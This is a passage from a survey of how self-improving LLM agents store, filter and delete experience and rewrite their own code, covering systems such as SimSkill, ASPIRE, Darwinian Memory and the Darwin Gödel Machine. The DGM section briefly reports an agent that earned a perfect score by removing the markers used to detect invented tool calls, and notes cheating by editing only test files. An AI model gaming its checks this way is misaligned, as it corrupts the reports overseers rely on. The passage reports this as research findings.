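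A failed task can also correct an agent's assumptions about its environment. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that teaches itself to use SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. The agent had no notes on bicycle-sharing schemes and concluded that SUMO could not simulate them. It tried three times to support this conclusion, and each time a separate critic agent showed that a supposed limitation came from a mistake in the setup. The agent saved no new skill, but it saved a page on what SUMO can and cannot do with shared bicycles and corrected two older pages.

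### When a library does not help

SimSkill ran for about 80 hours on Claude Opus 5, choosing its own tasks. By the end, it had saved 150 skills, which combine written instructions with scripts, and 153 pages of facts. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and gave it to three other models. They compared each model's results with its results in plain Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on two held-out sets of 40 tasks. Claude Opus 5 checked the results by rerunning the simulations.

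| Model | Standard tasks, plain | Standard tasks, SimSkill | Hard tasks, plain | Hard tasks, SimSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | 38 | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | One more than with SimSkill | One fewer than plain | Same as with SimSkill | Same as plain |

GLM-5.2's accuracy did not improve, but its median cost on the standard tasks fell by about 31% and its median time by about 52%. The median cost rose for the other two models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how reliably a model follows long instructions, delegates work and acts on what it retrieves.

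The table overstates the effect of memory, because SimSkill also adds the critic and a procedure for retrying. Liu and colleagues tested these two additions on the standard tasks without any saved material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 34 tasks, the same number as without them, so its gain of four came from the library. Qwen3.7-Max went from 13 to 16, so the library accounts for the other seven of its ten extra tasks. For both models, skills alone helped slightly more than facts alone, and having both was best. Many of these differences are only one to three tasks, and Liu and colleagues made no such comparison on the hard tasks.

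The library also came from a different model, so the results show that one model can use what another has learned. They are weaker evidence that a model can improve on its own. ACE's results on AppWorld are better evidence of that.

### Skills for robots

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and several universities, applies the idea to robots. A coding agent writes a program to control a robot, runs it and examines a record of every perception, planning and movement step. In one simulated task, the robot could see a radio on a table but never reached it. The record showed that the program kept choosing places to stand that were too close to the table, so the route planner rejected them. The agent changed the program to try approaching from several angles.

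One system saved a repair as general advice to try other directions around an object if the planner keeps failing near an obstacle. A saved skill describes the signs of the failure, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code. Before a skill enters the library, a fresh agent has to use it to repeat the success on the original task.

Skills saved from 90 short tasks helped the agent with longer tasks it had never practised. The agent succeeded in 31% of trials, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent. The two systems differ in many ways, but success also rose steadily as Lu and colleagues expanded the library from no skills to those from 25, 50 and then 90 tasks.

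Lu and colleagues then gave three skills from simulation to an agent programming a real two-armed robot, which had different hardware and software commands. With the relevant skill, the robot lifted a drink can in 19 of 20 trials instead of 13, and the agent used 6.6 million tokens to reach its first working program instead of 61.9 million. The robot opened and pushed a drawer in 11 of 20 trials with the skill and in none without it. It placed a bowl on a plate in every trial with or without the skill, but the skill reduced token use. The researchers chose the skill for each task themselves, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could find the right one in a large library.

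A stronger model may benefit less from the library. On one set of ten simulated tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 started with no saved skills and reached 99.2% after debugging its programs, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 56%. If a model can already solve the tasks on its own, saved skills can't raise its score much, although they could still save time.

### Code or text

Code is easier to check than written advice. *Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) saves both, but adds a new tool to the store only after it passes model-written tests, while written lessons go in untested. The tests protect against tools that crash or give obviously wrong results. They are less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the task, because the same model writes the tool and the tests and may repeat its mistake. A loop can also test text, as ASPIRE's rule shows, but each test takes a full attempt at a task, and the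 result depends partly on how the model interprets the advice.

Programs also combine more predictably, since one can call another and use its output. SimSkill built a skill for reconstructing traffic from GPS data mostly from skills it already had. Written lessons combine only when the model reads them together, and the model has to resolve any conflicts between them itself.

In *Experience-Guided Adaptation of Inference-Time Reasoning Strategies*, Stein, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that advice in a prompt cannot remove a tool, change how randomly the model chooses its words, or replace a long agent loop with a single call. Their system saves whole problem-solving procedures as runnable programs, along with general notes on when each works. In their tests, having the model write code was the best procedure for logic puzzles but one of the worst for recommending films. The system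 was up to 14% more accurate than the strongest alternatives and up to 111 times cheaper to run, not counting the cost of updating its memory.

When an agent uses saved code in the wrong situation, the code often fails visibly. One of SimSkill's older scripts for downloading maps failed when the GPS task needed an area with negative longitudes. The agent found the fault and repaired the script for every skill that used it. Saved code can also be wrong even when it runs normally. A later task revealed that restoring a saved simulation could schedule the same vehicles twice, so the agent added a warning to an existing forecasting skill.

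Misapplied advice produces no error message. One lesson in the November study is to trust a clear success message after moving or deleting a file and not check again. That saves time when the message is reliable, but an agent that applied it to a less reliable tool would miss real failures. Written advice is also easier to transfer than code, because it isn't tied to specific commands. ASPIRE's advice was useful on a robot with different commands, where the original programs would not have run. SimSkill combines code and text, with scripts for steps that must run the same way every time and written instructions on when to use the scripts and how they can fail.

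## Deciding which experience to admit and which to delete

ReasoningBank, ACE and A-MEM save new entries without testing them, so they store mistakes along with good advice. A stricter admission rule can keep out some of these mistakes, and deletion can remove others later.

### Four rules for saving past attempts

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares four admission rules on three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another plans the next few seconds of driving for an autonomous car, and the third identifies attacks on networks of smart devices. Each agent saves whole attempts rather than lessons drawn from them. When given a new task, it retrieves one to four saved attempts at similar tasks and uses them as worked examples.

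The agents began with 100 or 180 correct examples and then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The table gives their success rates.

| What the agent saves | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts a model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

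Saving every attempt was worse than saving nothing, although the difference was tiny on the network task. The check against the correct answer, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, did best on all three tasks. The judging model nearly doubled the health agent's accuracy but made the driving agent perform worse than it did with its original examples.

The health agent's judge was very lenient. It accepted every attempt that the agent signaled it had finished, about 1,780 of 2,392. The agent solved only about 750 tasks, so at most 42% of the saved attempts can have been correct. The agent was still much more accurate than it was with the fixed memory, probably because a larger store is more likely to hold something close to the new task.

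An unfiltered loop can also do harm when it saves changes to the agent itself. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses the causes of system failures and adds to its own knowledge and tools as it works. When a check screened each proposed change and rejected 37% of them, the agent's accuracy roughly doubled over 12 periods. Without the check, accuracy rose at first but ended below that of a version that never changed.

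### How saved mistakes spread

Xiong and colleagues trace these results to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the old output, which helps if the old attempt was right. They found this tendency in all three agents, and when they ran the driving agent on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

When the old attempt was wrong, the agent can repeat the mistake, save the new attempt, and later retrieve it too, which is called error propagation. To measure this, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same examples but was given the correct route in each. The gap widened over time when the agent saved everything or relied on the judging model, but narrowed when it saved only attempts that passed the check against the correct answer.

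A correct record can also be a poor guide. In misaligned experience replay, the retrieved task looks much like the new one, but the agent's output is quite different from the saved output. For example, a question about a patient's latest blood test might resemble one about the latest prescription but need a different table in the database. An admission filter can't easily catch such records because they are correct and cause problems only when the agent tries to use them.

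*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports related problems in agents working on long AI research projects. Saved experience sometimes kept an agent committed to an early misjudgement, or to a reasonable direction when starting over would have led to a better one.

### How accurate the filter has to be

Suppose an agent succeeds on a share p of its tasks. Its filter accepts a share t of the successes and, by mistake, a share f of the failures. Out of all attempts, the agent then saves pt correct ones and (1 − p)f wrong ones, so the share of saved items that are correct is

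pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 40% of attempts succeed (p = 0.4) and the filter accepts 90% of the successes (t = 0.9). Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 36 of the 40 successes. If it also accepts 30% of the failures (f = 0.3), it saves 18 of the 60, and 67% of the saved items are correct. If it accepts only 5% of the failures (f = 0.05), it saves 3 of them, and 92% of the saved items are correct.

Harder tasks need a stricter filter. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten, the same two filters give stores that are 25% and 67% correct. Rejecting good attempts does much less damage than accepting bad ones. With p back at 0.4 and f at 0.05, a filter that accepts only 45% of the successes still gives a store that is 86% correct, though the store grows half as fast. The formula treats p as fixed, but a bad store lowers p through experience-following, which makes the next round of saved items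 worse.

Real filters can do much worse than the better of these cases. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) had a model rate each candidate fact five times on how well the available context supported it, and saved the fact if the ratings averaged at least 0.7. The researchers made half of the test facts false by changing one detail in each. On two sets of real conversations, 66% and 63% of the admitted facts were correct, and the filter accepted 58% and 93% of the true ones. By the formula, it must have accepted about 30% and 54% of the false ones. On short, unambiguous texts, nearly 99% of the admitted facts were correct, which Zhang and Li treat as an upper bound.

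Scoring notes for relevance, novelty or recency can't separate correct notes from incorrect ones. If Alice graduated in 2012, a note that gives the year as 2015 is just as relevant and new as the correct one. Lessons are probably harder to check than facts, because a lesson is a claim about future tasks, which no source text can confirm.

### Checking new code by independent agreement

Saved code allows stricter checks. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (Chuang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about merchants' transactions by writing expressions in a small programming language with operators such as sum and maximum. At first the agent can total all of a merchant's sales but not the sales to each buyer. When it keeps getting questions that require something the language can't express, it writes a new operator.

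It has no answer key, so it admits the operator only if it passes these checks:

1. The model writes the operator twice, the second time from the question alone and in a different coding style. Both versions must give the same results on the records of 63 synthetic merchants and on awkward inputs such as empty lists.
2. The results must obey a conservation law stated with operators the system already trusts. The totals for each buyer, for instance, must add up to the merchant's overall total.
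3. For each new question that the operator makes answerable, two separately written expressions must agree on every record.

To test the admission rule, Chuang and colleagues introduced small faults, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, into 14 admitted operators. The rule rejected all 138 faulty variants, even when a model from a different family wrote the second version. When the researchers put the same fault into both versions, comparing them no longer helped, but checking the conservation laws still caught all but 10 of the variants. A rule that admitted any operator that ran would have let in 129.

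The rule also rejected one of the 14 correct operators. With p = 0.4, these figures imply that about 90% of the store would be correct, even if both versions always share the same fault. A judging model rejected all 138 faulty variants, but also 2 of the correct operators. The main advantage of the agreement rule is therefore that anyone can rerun its checks and get the same verdict.

This domain suits such a rule because every answer is an exact number, the programs change nothing outside themselves, and the agent can run each one on every record with little computation. Totals and counts also provide the conservation laws. The agent never managed to add the capability it needed most often to answer its questions, which was finding the most frequent value in a list. No conservation law applies to that capability, and the drafts usually broke the language's strict rules on permitted code.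 Across six runs, only 41 of 384 drafts (11%) passed.

The test faults were also coding slips. A misunderstanding of the question could still get through, as with Mem2Evolve's model-written tests, because both versions might share it. Advice such as "reproduce the bug before changing the code" is even harder to check this way, because it has no exact output for two versions to agree on.

### Deleting what goes unused or doesn't help

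Xiong and colleagues tested three deletion rules on their agents. The simplest uses retrieval frequency. If N(t) is the number of times the agent has retrieved a record by time t, the rule deletes the record when

N(t) − N(t′) ≤ α

where t′ is the start of the latest period. For the health agent, each period was 200 tasks and α was zero, so the agent deleted any record it hadn't retrieved in that time.

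Another rule uses average usefulness. After each task, an evaluator gives the attempt a score Φ. The rule deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it more than n times and

(1/N(t)) Σₘ Φₘ ≤ β

where the sum covers all the tasks for which the agent retrieved it. With n at 5 and β at 0.7, a record that the agent used on ten tasks and that accompanied only six successes would go.

The third rule combines the two tests. The published formula multiplies them, which would delete a record only if it failed both. But the combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone in every experiment, so the agents probably deleted records that failed either test.

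| Evaluator | Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Correct answers | Frequency | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Correct answers | Usefulness | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Correct answers | Combined | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| Judging model | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Judging model | Frequency | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
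| Judging model | Usefulness | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Judging model | Combined | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |

Deleting by usefulness improved all three agents when correct answers were available for scoring. The records it removed were largely cases of misaligned replay. Deleting by frequency barely changed accuracy but cut the stores by 60% to 83%. Combining the two rules left the health agent with 248 records instead of 1,012 and still raised its accuracy by four points.

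When a model did the judging, deleting by usefulness lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%, well below its score when it saved nothing. Xiong and colleagues explain that the judge lacked knowledge of the task and sometimes rated good records as bad. Deleting by retrieval frequency is safer with a poor judge because it only counts retrievals.

Average usefulness is a rough measure even when the scores are right. The health agent retrieves four records at a time, and a failure counts against all four. A good record that is retrieved mainly on hard tasks will also look worse than it is.

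### Darwinian Memory

Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, combine use, age and reliability in a single score. Their agent operates Android apps. It divides each task into smaller ones and saves the taps and swipes that completed each part, along with a description of the starting screen and the goal. When a similar part comes up again, the agent usually replays the saved actions. Each saved routine has a survival value

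S = [ln(1 + n) + v] × 1/(1 + e^(0.5(Δ − h))) × 1/(1 + K)

where n is the number of times the agent has reused the routine, Δ is the time since it last did so, and K is the number of failures. The bonus v is 1 for new routines, which gives them a grace period. The half-life h is 30 + 15 ln(1 + n) steps, so the score of a popular routine takes longer to fall.

A new routine starts with a score of about 1. One that the agent has reused seven times and still uses scores about 2.1 without the bonus. One failure halves that score, and two reduce it to a third. If the agent stops using the routine, its score halves after about 61 steps and is almost zero ten steps later.

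When the store is full, the system ranks the routines by score and deletes those below the point where the score curve bends most sharply. If the routine at that point scores above average, the system enlarges the store instead. It also deletes any routine that fails three times. Occasionally the agent ignores a saved routine and tries the job from scratch. If it finds a shorter way, the new routine replaces the old one.

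On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in real apps, an agent using Qwen2.5-VL-72B with memory and pruning succeeded on 66.4% of tasks after five rounds. It reached 41.0% without memory and 39.2% with memory but no pruning. Removing other parts of the system also lowered the score to about the no-memory level or below, so pruning was necessary but didn't produce the gain by itself. The agent repeated the same tasks in every round, so the results are better evidence about routine work than about new tasks.

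Mi and colleagues also work out how pure a store becomes through deletion alone. Let p again be the share of new items that are correct. On each reuse, a check deletes a wrong item with probability w and a correct one, by mistake, with probability c. In the long run, the share of correct items settles at

p / (p + (1 − p)c/w)

If 40% of the items entering the store are correct (p = 0.4), and pruning deletes 90% of the wrong items (w = 0.9) and 10% of the correct ones (c = 0.1), the store ends up 86% correct. Mi and colleagues argue that waiting for three failures before deleting an item makes wrongful deletion much rarer, because its probability falls to about c³. That would be true if the failures had to be consecutive. But in their published algorithm, a success doesn't reset the count, so a good routine that the agent uses often enough will eventually fail three times and be deleted.

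### Separating what is stored from what is used

A system can also keep an item but leave it out of the prompt. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, store every observation permanently and choose which ones the model sees for each question. Suppose Mira has changed jobs. Her old employer is misleading when someone asks where she works now, but it is the right answer to where she worked before.

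With GPT-5.6 Luna, the system answered 91.9%, 93.6% and 74.0% of questions correctly on three sets that test memory for facts. When Li and Li let outdated facts count as current, these figures fell to 68.6%, 60.3% and 51.0%. Blocking the retrieval of replaced facts lowered accuracy less, by about 3 to 9 points. The drawback of this design is that a model has to read through the stored history for each question.

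Being more selective about which memories enter the prompt can help even when the store stays the same. In one experiment in *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), leaving out memories with a low influence score cut failures from 42.5% to 25.0%. The system still has to recognise which memories are out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that outdated experience lost much of its benefit whether the agent kept it as conversation, notes, retrieved entries or code.

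An agent may also relearn a deleted lesson from the records of attempts that the lesson shaped, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their system therefore keeps the records but no lessons. It writes guidance for each task from similar past attempts, then discards the guidance.

This system did best in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On ScienceWorld's simulated science experiments, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 52.6% of the tasks with this system, compared with 43.8% with raw records and 34.0% with saved lessons. The system also learns which kind of guidance suits which task, so discarding the lessons may account for only part of its lead. Mistakes can still return through the records.

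### When to show a memory, and to which agent

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, also control how long a memory stays in view. Their agent fixes bugs in large software projects and can draw on 300 earlier attempts, each with a transcript of 55,000 to 170,000 tokens. REM handles them as follows:

- **What to store:** a model condenses each attempt into about 270 tokens on where the bug was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it tested the fix. REM separately keeps a record of the actual edits and tests.
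- **When to recall:** the agent reads the most relevant summary at the start. It sees the record of edits only if one of its own tests or checks fails.
- **What to forget:** the record leaves the prompt after one turn, while the summary stays. Both remain in the store.

Over three runs of 99 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent fixed 27.6% of the bugs with REM and 24.9% without memory. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), although REM was ahead in all three runs and cost 17% less. With the summary alone, the agent fixed 26.9%, so the record of edits added little. When the record stayed in the prompt after its first use, the agent fixed 24.9%, the same as without memory.

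Chen and colleagues then tried five models. The table shows the share of bugs fixed in one run of each.

| Model | No memory | Summary only | Full REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 24.2% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 47.5% |

Memory helped the weaker models or left them unchanged, but it made the two strongest worse. Opus 4.8 still reached only 42.4% when the researchers gave it a summary of the attempt that the benchmark labels as related, so poor retrieval doesn't explain the decline. Chen and colleagues think the summary displaces the reasoning of a model that would have found the bug by itself. With a single run per model, the two-point drop for Sonnet 5 could easily be chance. The eight-task drop for Opus 4.8 is harder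 to attribute to chance, since Sonnet 4.5's three runs without memory differed by only three tasks.

Other evidence on strong models is mixed. *MemoryTax* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 on memory for a long conversation, and suggests that strong models need less designed memory and better tools for searching the original record. But in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a strong model kept improving as its prompt grew to include all 191 saved guidelines, while a weak one gained most from about 29. The strong model's completion rate on the harder tasks rose from 60.4% to 72.9%, but this gain is only about five tasks and could be noise.

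The kind of memory may explain the disagreement. REM gives the agent an account of one earlier bug, which can mislead a capable model, while a large set of guidelines doesn't point to any particular fix. Chen and colleagues recommend briefly testing each new model without memory before deciding whether to give it any.

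## Archives of agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that rewrites its own program can break the tools it would need to repair the damage. A bad lesson can also mislead an agent, but it leaves the program unchanged. Researchers have proposed three ways to decide whether to keep a code change: prove beforehand that it will help, undo it later if rewards have not risen, or test the new version on a benchmark.

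### Proof before the change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine runs two programs side by side. One works on the machine's tasks and may be crude at first. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the resources each operation uses and what is known about the environment. The axioms also define a utility u, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

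The proof searcher generates candidate programs, each with an attempted proof, until it proves that

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep the present program at time t)

The machine then runs the new program, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that the machine can't get stuck at a local optimum, provided its axioms are consistent, even though its rule resembles keep-if-better. Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later. If switching now is worth more than that, it is worth more than waiting for a better rewrite. Because u includes all future reward, the comparison also covers the effects of switching on later rewrites.

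The proof only has to establish which utility is larger, without calculating either one. For example, the machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time the change takes. It could even change its own goal, but only if it could prove that the new goal was better by the standards of the old one.

Many real improvements have no such proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass over some helpful changes. It also misses changes whose proofs would take too much time or memory. For language-model agents, there are no axioms from which to work out in advance whether a change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the value of a new tool depends on how the model was trained and on the task. A testing tool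 that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

### Undoing changes that did not pay

The success-story algorithm makes the change first and judges it afterwards. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, designed it for a learner that lives one continuous life and can't go back to try again. Before each change, the learner saves a copy of whatever it is about to overwrite. From time to time it runs a check:

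1. It calculates its average reward per unit of time since the latest batch of changes began, and since the batch before that began. If there is no earlier batch, it uses its whole life.
2. If the more recent rate is higher, the latest batch stays. Otherwise the learner restores the old code and repeats the comparison for the batch before.
3. When a batch passes, or none is left, the learner records the time and its total reward. The next batch starts from there.

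Let R(t) be the total reward by the present time t, and let t₁ to t_V be the starting times of the batches that survive. After every check,

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(t_V)]/(t − t_V)

Each surviving batch therefore marks the start of a period in which rewards have come faster, measured up to the present.

Suppose a bug-fixing agent makes change A at hour 100, after fixing 20 bugs. At hour 200, having fixed 50 in total, it runs a check, keeps A and makes change B. By hour 300 it has fixed 70. It has fixed 0.20 bugs an hour since B, which is lower than its rate of 0.25 since A, so it undoes B. It keeps A because 0.25 is higher than its lifetime rate of 0.23.

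Reward that arrives after later changes also counts in favour of earlier ones, so a change that did nothing useful by itself can survive by making a better change possible. Whether it survives depends on when the learner runs the check. If a change had no immediate effect and its benefits appeared only after hour 200, a check at hour 200 would undo it, while a first check at hour 300 might keep it. Schmidhuber and colleagues know of no generally good schedule for the checks, although the learner can adjust the timing itself.

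In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a growing set of goals in a maze. It searched for small programs that reached each goal, and after every success it made that program's instructions more likely in later searches. The agent needed about 1.82 million steps in total when it never undid a change, and 873,000 with the success-story algorithm. With the algorithm, only 63 changes were still in force at the end, compared with 996 without it. After reaching the fifth goal, the agent had become too biased toward the shortest solution for that goal. As time passed without new rewards, the algorithm undid some of the changes behind this bias, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner.

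Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, calls the method "very simple but general". Its weakness is that the learner has only one history to judge from. If the bugs happen to get easier to fix after a change, the reward rate rises and a useless change survives. A benchmark avoids this by giving every version the same tasks, but it measures only performance on those tasks.

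### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) takes its name from Schmidhuber's machine but replaces the proofs with benchmark tests. In the main experiment, it starts with one coding agent that runs on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This agent has a tool for running shell commands and a crude editing tool that can only show or overwrite whole files. The DGM then repeats the following steps:

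1. It draws a parent from the archive, with a probability that depends on the parent's score and how many working children it already has.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the attempted repair, and the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
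3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 SWE-bench tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The DGM discards all other children.

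The admission rule excludes only agents that cannot make further changes. A child that scores far below its parent still enters the archive, because it might lead to better agents. On SWE-bench, about 51% of the children were admitted.

The staged tests save money. Evaluating one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so testing 80 agents on all 200 would cost more than $90,000 at that rate.

The diagnosis step is risky because a model shown the hidden tests could propose changes that give away the answers. Zhang and colleagues instructed o1 to suggest only improvements that would help with any project. They also inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions.

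The DGM also assumes that agents that are better at coding are also better at modifying themselves. This is plausible, but the benchmark score measures only part of the process, because the agent writes the code for each change while o1 decides what to change. Scores can also be misleading. In a separate run, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented tool calls.

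### How the DGM chooses a parent

Let αᵢ be agent i's score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and nᵢ the number of its children that can edit code. The DGM calculates

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5)))

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

and draws agent i with probability

pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

The first term is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. It is steepest at a score of 0.5, and the factor of 10 sets how steep it is. The second term gives a bonus to agents that the DGM has rarely built on. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible.

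Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Score | Working children | s | h | s × h | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best agent is not the most likely parent, because the DGM has already built on it four times. If none of the three agents had children, their chances of selection would be 61%, 33% and 6%. Even the worst agent always has some chance of being selected, so any line of development can still continue.

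Because the formula counts only working children, an agent whose children all break keeps its full bonus, and the DGM may go on choosing it as a parent.

### Eighty rounds of self-editing

In runs that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, the DGM produced 80 new agents on each of two benchmarks. The best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Python, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used during the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

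The Polyglot scores show why the full test matters. The first agent scored almost the same on the full test and the smaller set, so the smaller set was not noticeably easier for it. But the winner scored seven points higher on the smaller set, probably because the DGM had used those tasks to select it. There is no similar comparison for the SWE-bench score of 50.0%.

Many of the improvements were ordinary software engineering. The DGM gave the editing tool a way to view selected lines and replace a specific piece of text. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one. One change added a check that rejects a repair if it alters only test files, which blocks the crudest form of the cheating described in the bug-fixing example.

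The result was about as good as what people had built for the same model. On the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced by April 2025 scored 51.0%. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists several later systems that score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. One of them, Live-SWE-agent, raised its score from 70.6% to 75.4%. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the agent edits its scaffold while working on a task instead of searching for a better agent beforehand.

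Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both, but the system kept them and later produced a descendant that beat all its predecessors.

The dips fit the idea of stepping stones, but they could also be noise. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a child that scores lower than its parent may be just as good. Keeping it is useful either way, because a permissive archive protects promising agents from both bad luck and misleading scores.

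The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The better agents tended to cost more to run, although some expensive ones did worse than cheaper ones.

### Removing the archive or the self-editing

Zhang and colleagues tested three reduced versions of the DGM. One keeps no archive and always builds on the latest working agent. Another keeps the archive but has the first agent write every change, so improvements in coding never help with later modifications. The third, which they call DGM Greedy, always builds on the agent with the best score.

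| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Always building on the latest agent barely improved scores on SWE-bench and gave no gain on Polyglot, because a bad change became the starting point for every later agent. Building on the best agent so far instead raised scores by 16 or 17 points, and also letting lower-scoring agents be parents added another 8 to 10. Much of the archive's value therefore comes from being able to return to an earlier version, which does not require keeping weak agents as parents.

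Letting each agent modify itself also helped. When the first agent wrote every change instead, scores rose early and then levelled off, and only 32.5% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. This suggests that agents with higher scores were also better at modifying agents, though the comparison does not measure that skill directly.

The full DGM also used more computing on SWE-bench, costing more than twice as much as the version with no archive or the version with a fixed modifier, each of which cost about $10,000. The same number of iterations can cost different amounts because agents that fail the first test skip the rest. Spending more on the other two versions might have narrowed the gaps, but was unlikely to close them because their progress was flat.

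Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gaps of 8 to 10 points are large compared with that variation. No comparable estimate of this variation exists for SWE-bench, where a run costs far more.

### SICA: always start from the best

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, the system that DGM Greedy imitates. SICA also stores every earlier agent and its results, but it uses the archive mainly as a record. In each round, the best agent so far reads the record, chooses an improvement to its own code and implements it, without a separate model to diagnose the failures.

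SICA's idea of the best agent includes speed and cost as well as success. Its utility is

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

SICA halves an agent's score on a task if the agent runs out of time, so a correct but slow repair can score lower than giving up early. A correct repair that costs $2 and takes two minutes scores 0.85. An agent that gives up after 30 seconds and 50 cents scores 0.46. A correct repair that costs $6 and runs into the five-minute limit scores 0.30.

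Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. Because SICA can return to the best version, a poor round does not set back the whole search.

SICA's peak result is close to the DGM's, at about a third of the cost and with largely the same model. This is limited evidence against keeping weak agents as parents, because the two systems used different tasks, tools and time limits, and SICA's time limit lowered its starting score. Robeyns and colleagues also say that much of the early gain came from faster editing and lower costs, which SWE-bench scores do not normally reflect to the same degree. DGM Greedy gives a fairer comparison because the rest of the system stays the same.

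SICA also shows a disadvantage of always building on a single line of versions. Its early ideas strongly influenced later ones, and a poor early suggestion, such as caching open files, often led to a series of weak variations. Failed versions stayed in the record as warnings, but they did not reliably steer the agent towards new ideas.

Improvement also depends on the kind of task. SICA improved little in a separate run on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The first agent averaged 76% across the two sets, while one of its component models, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% when used alone at high effort. The main agent often passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well. A scaffold can give a model better ways to find and edit files, but it helps less when the model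 can answer without them.

### Do the improvements transfer?

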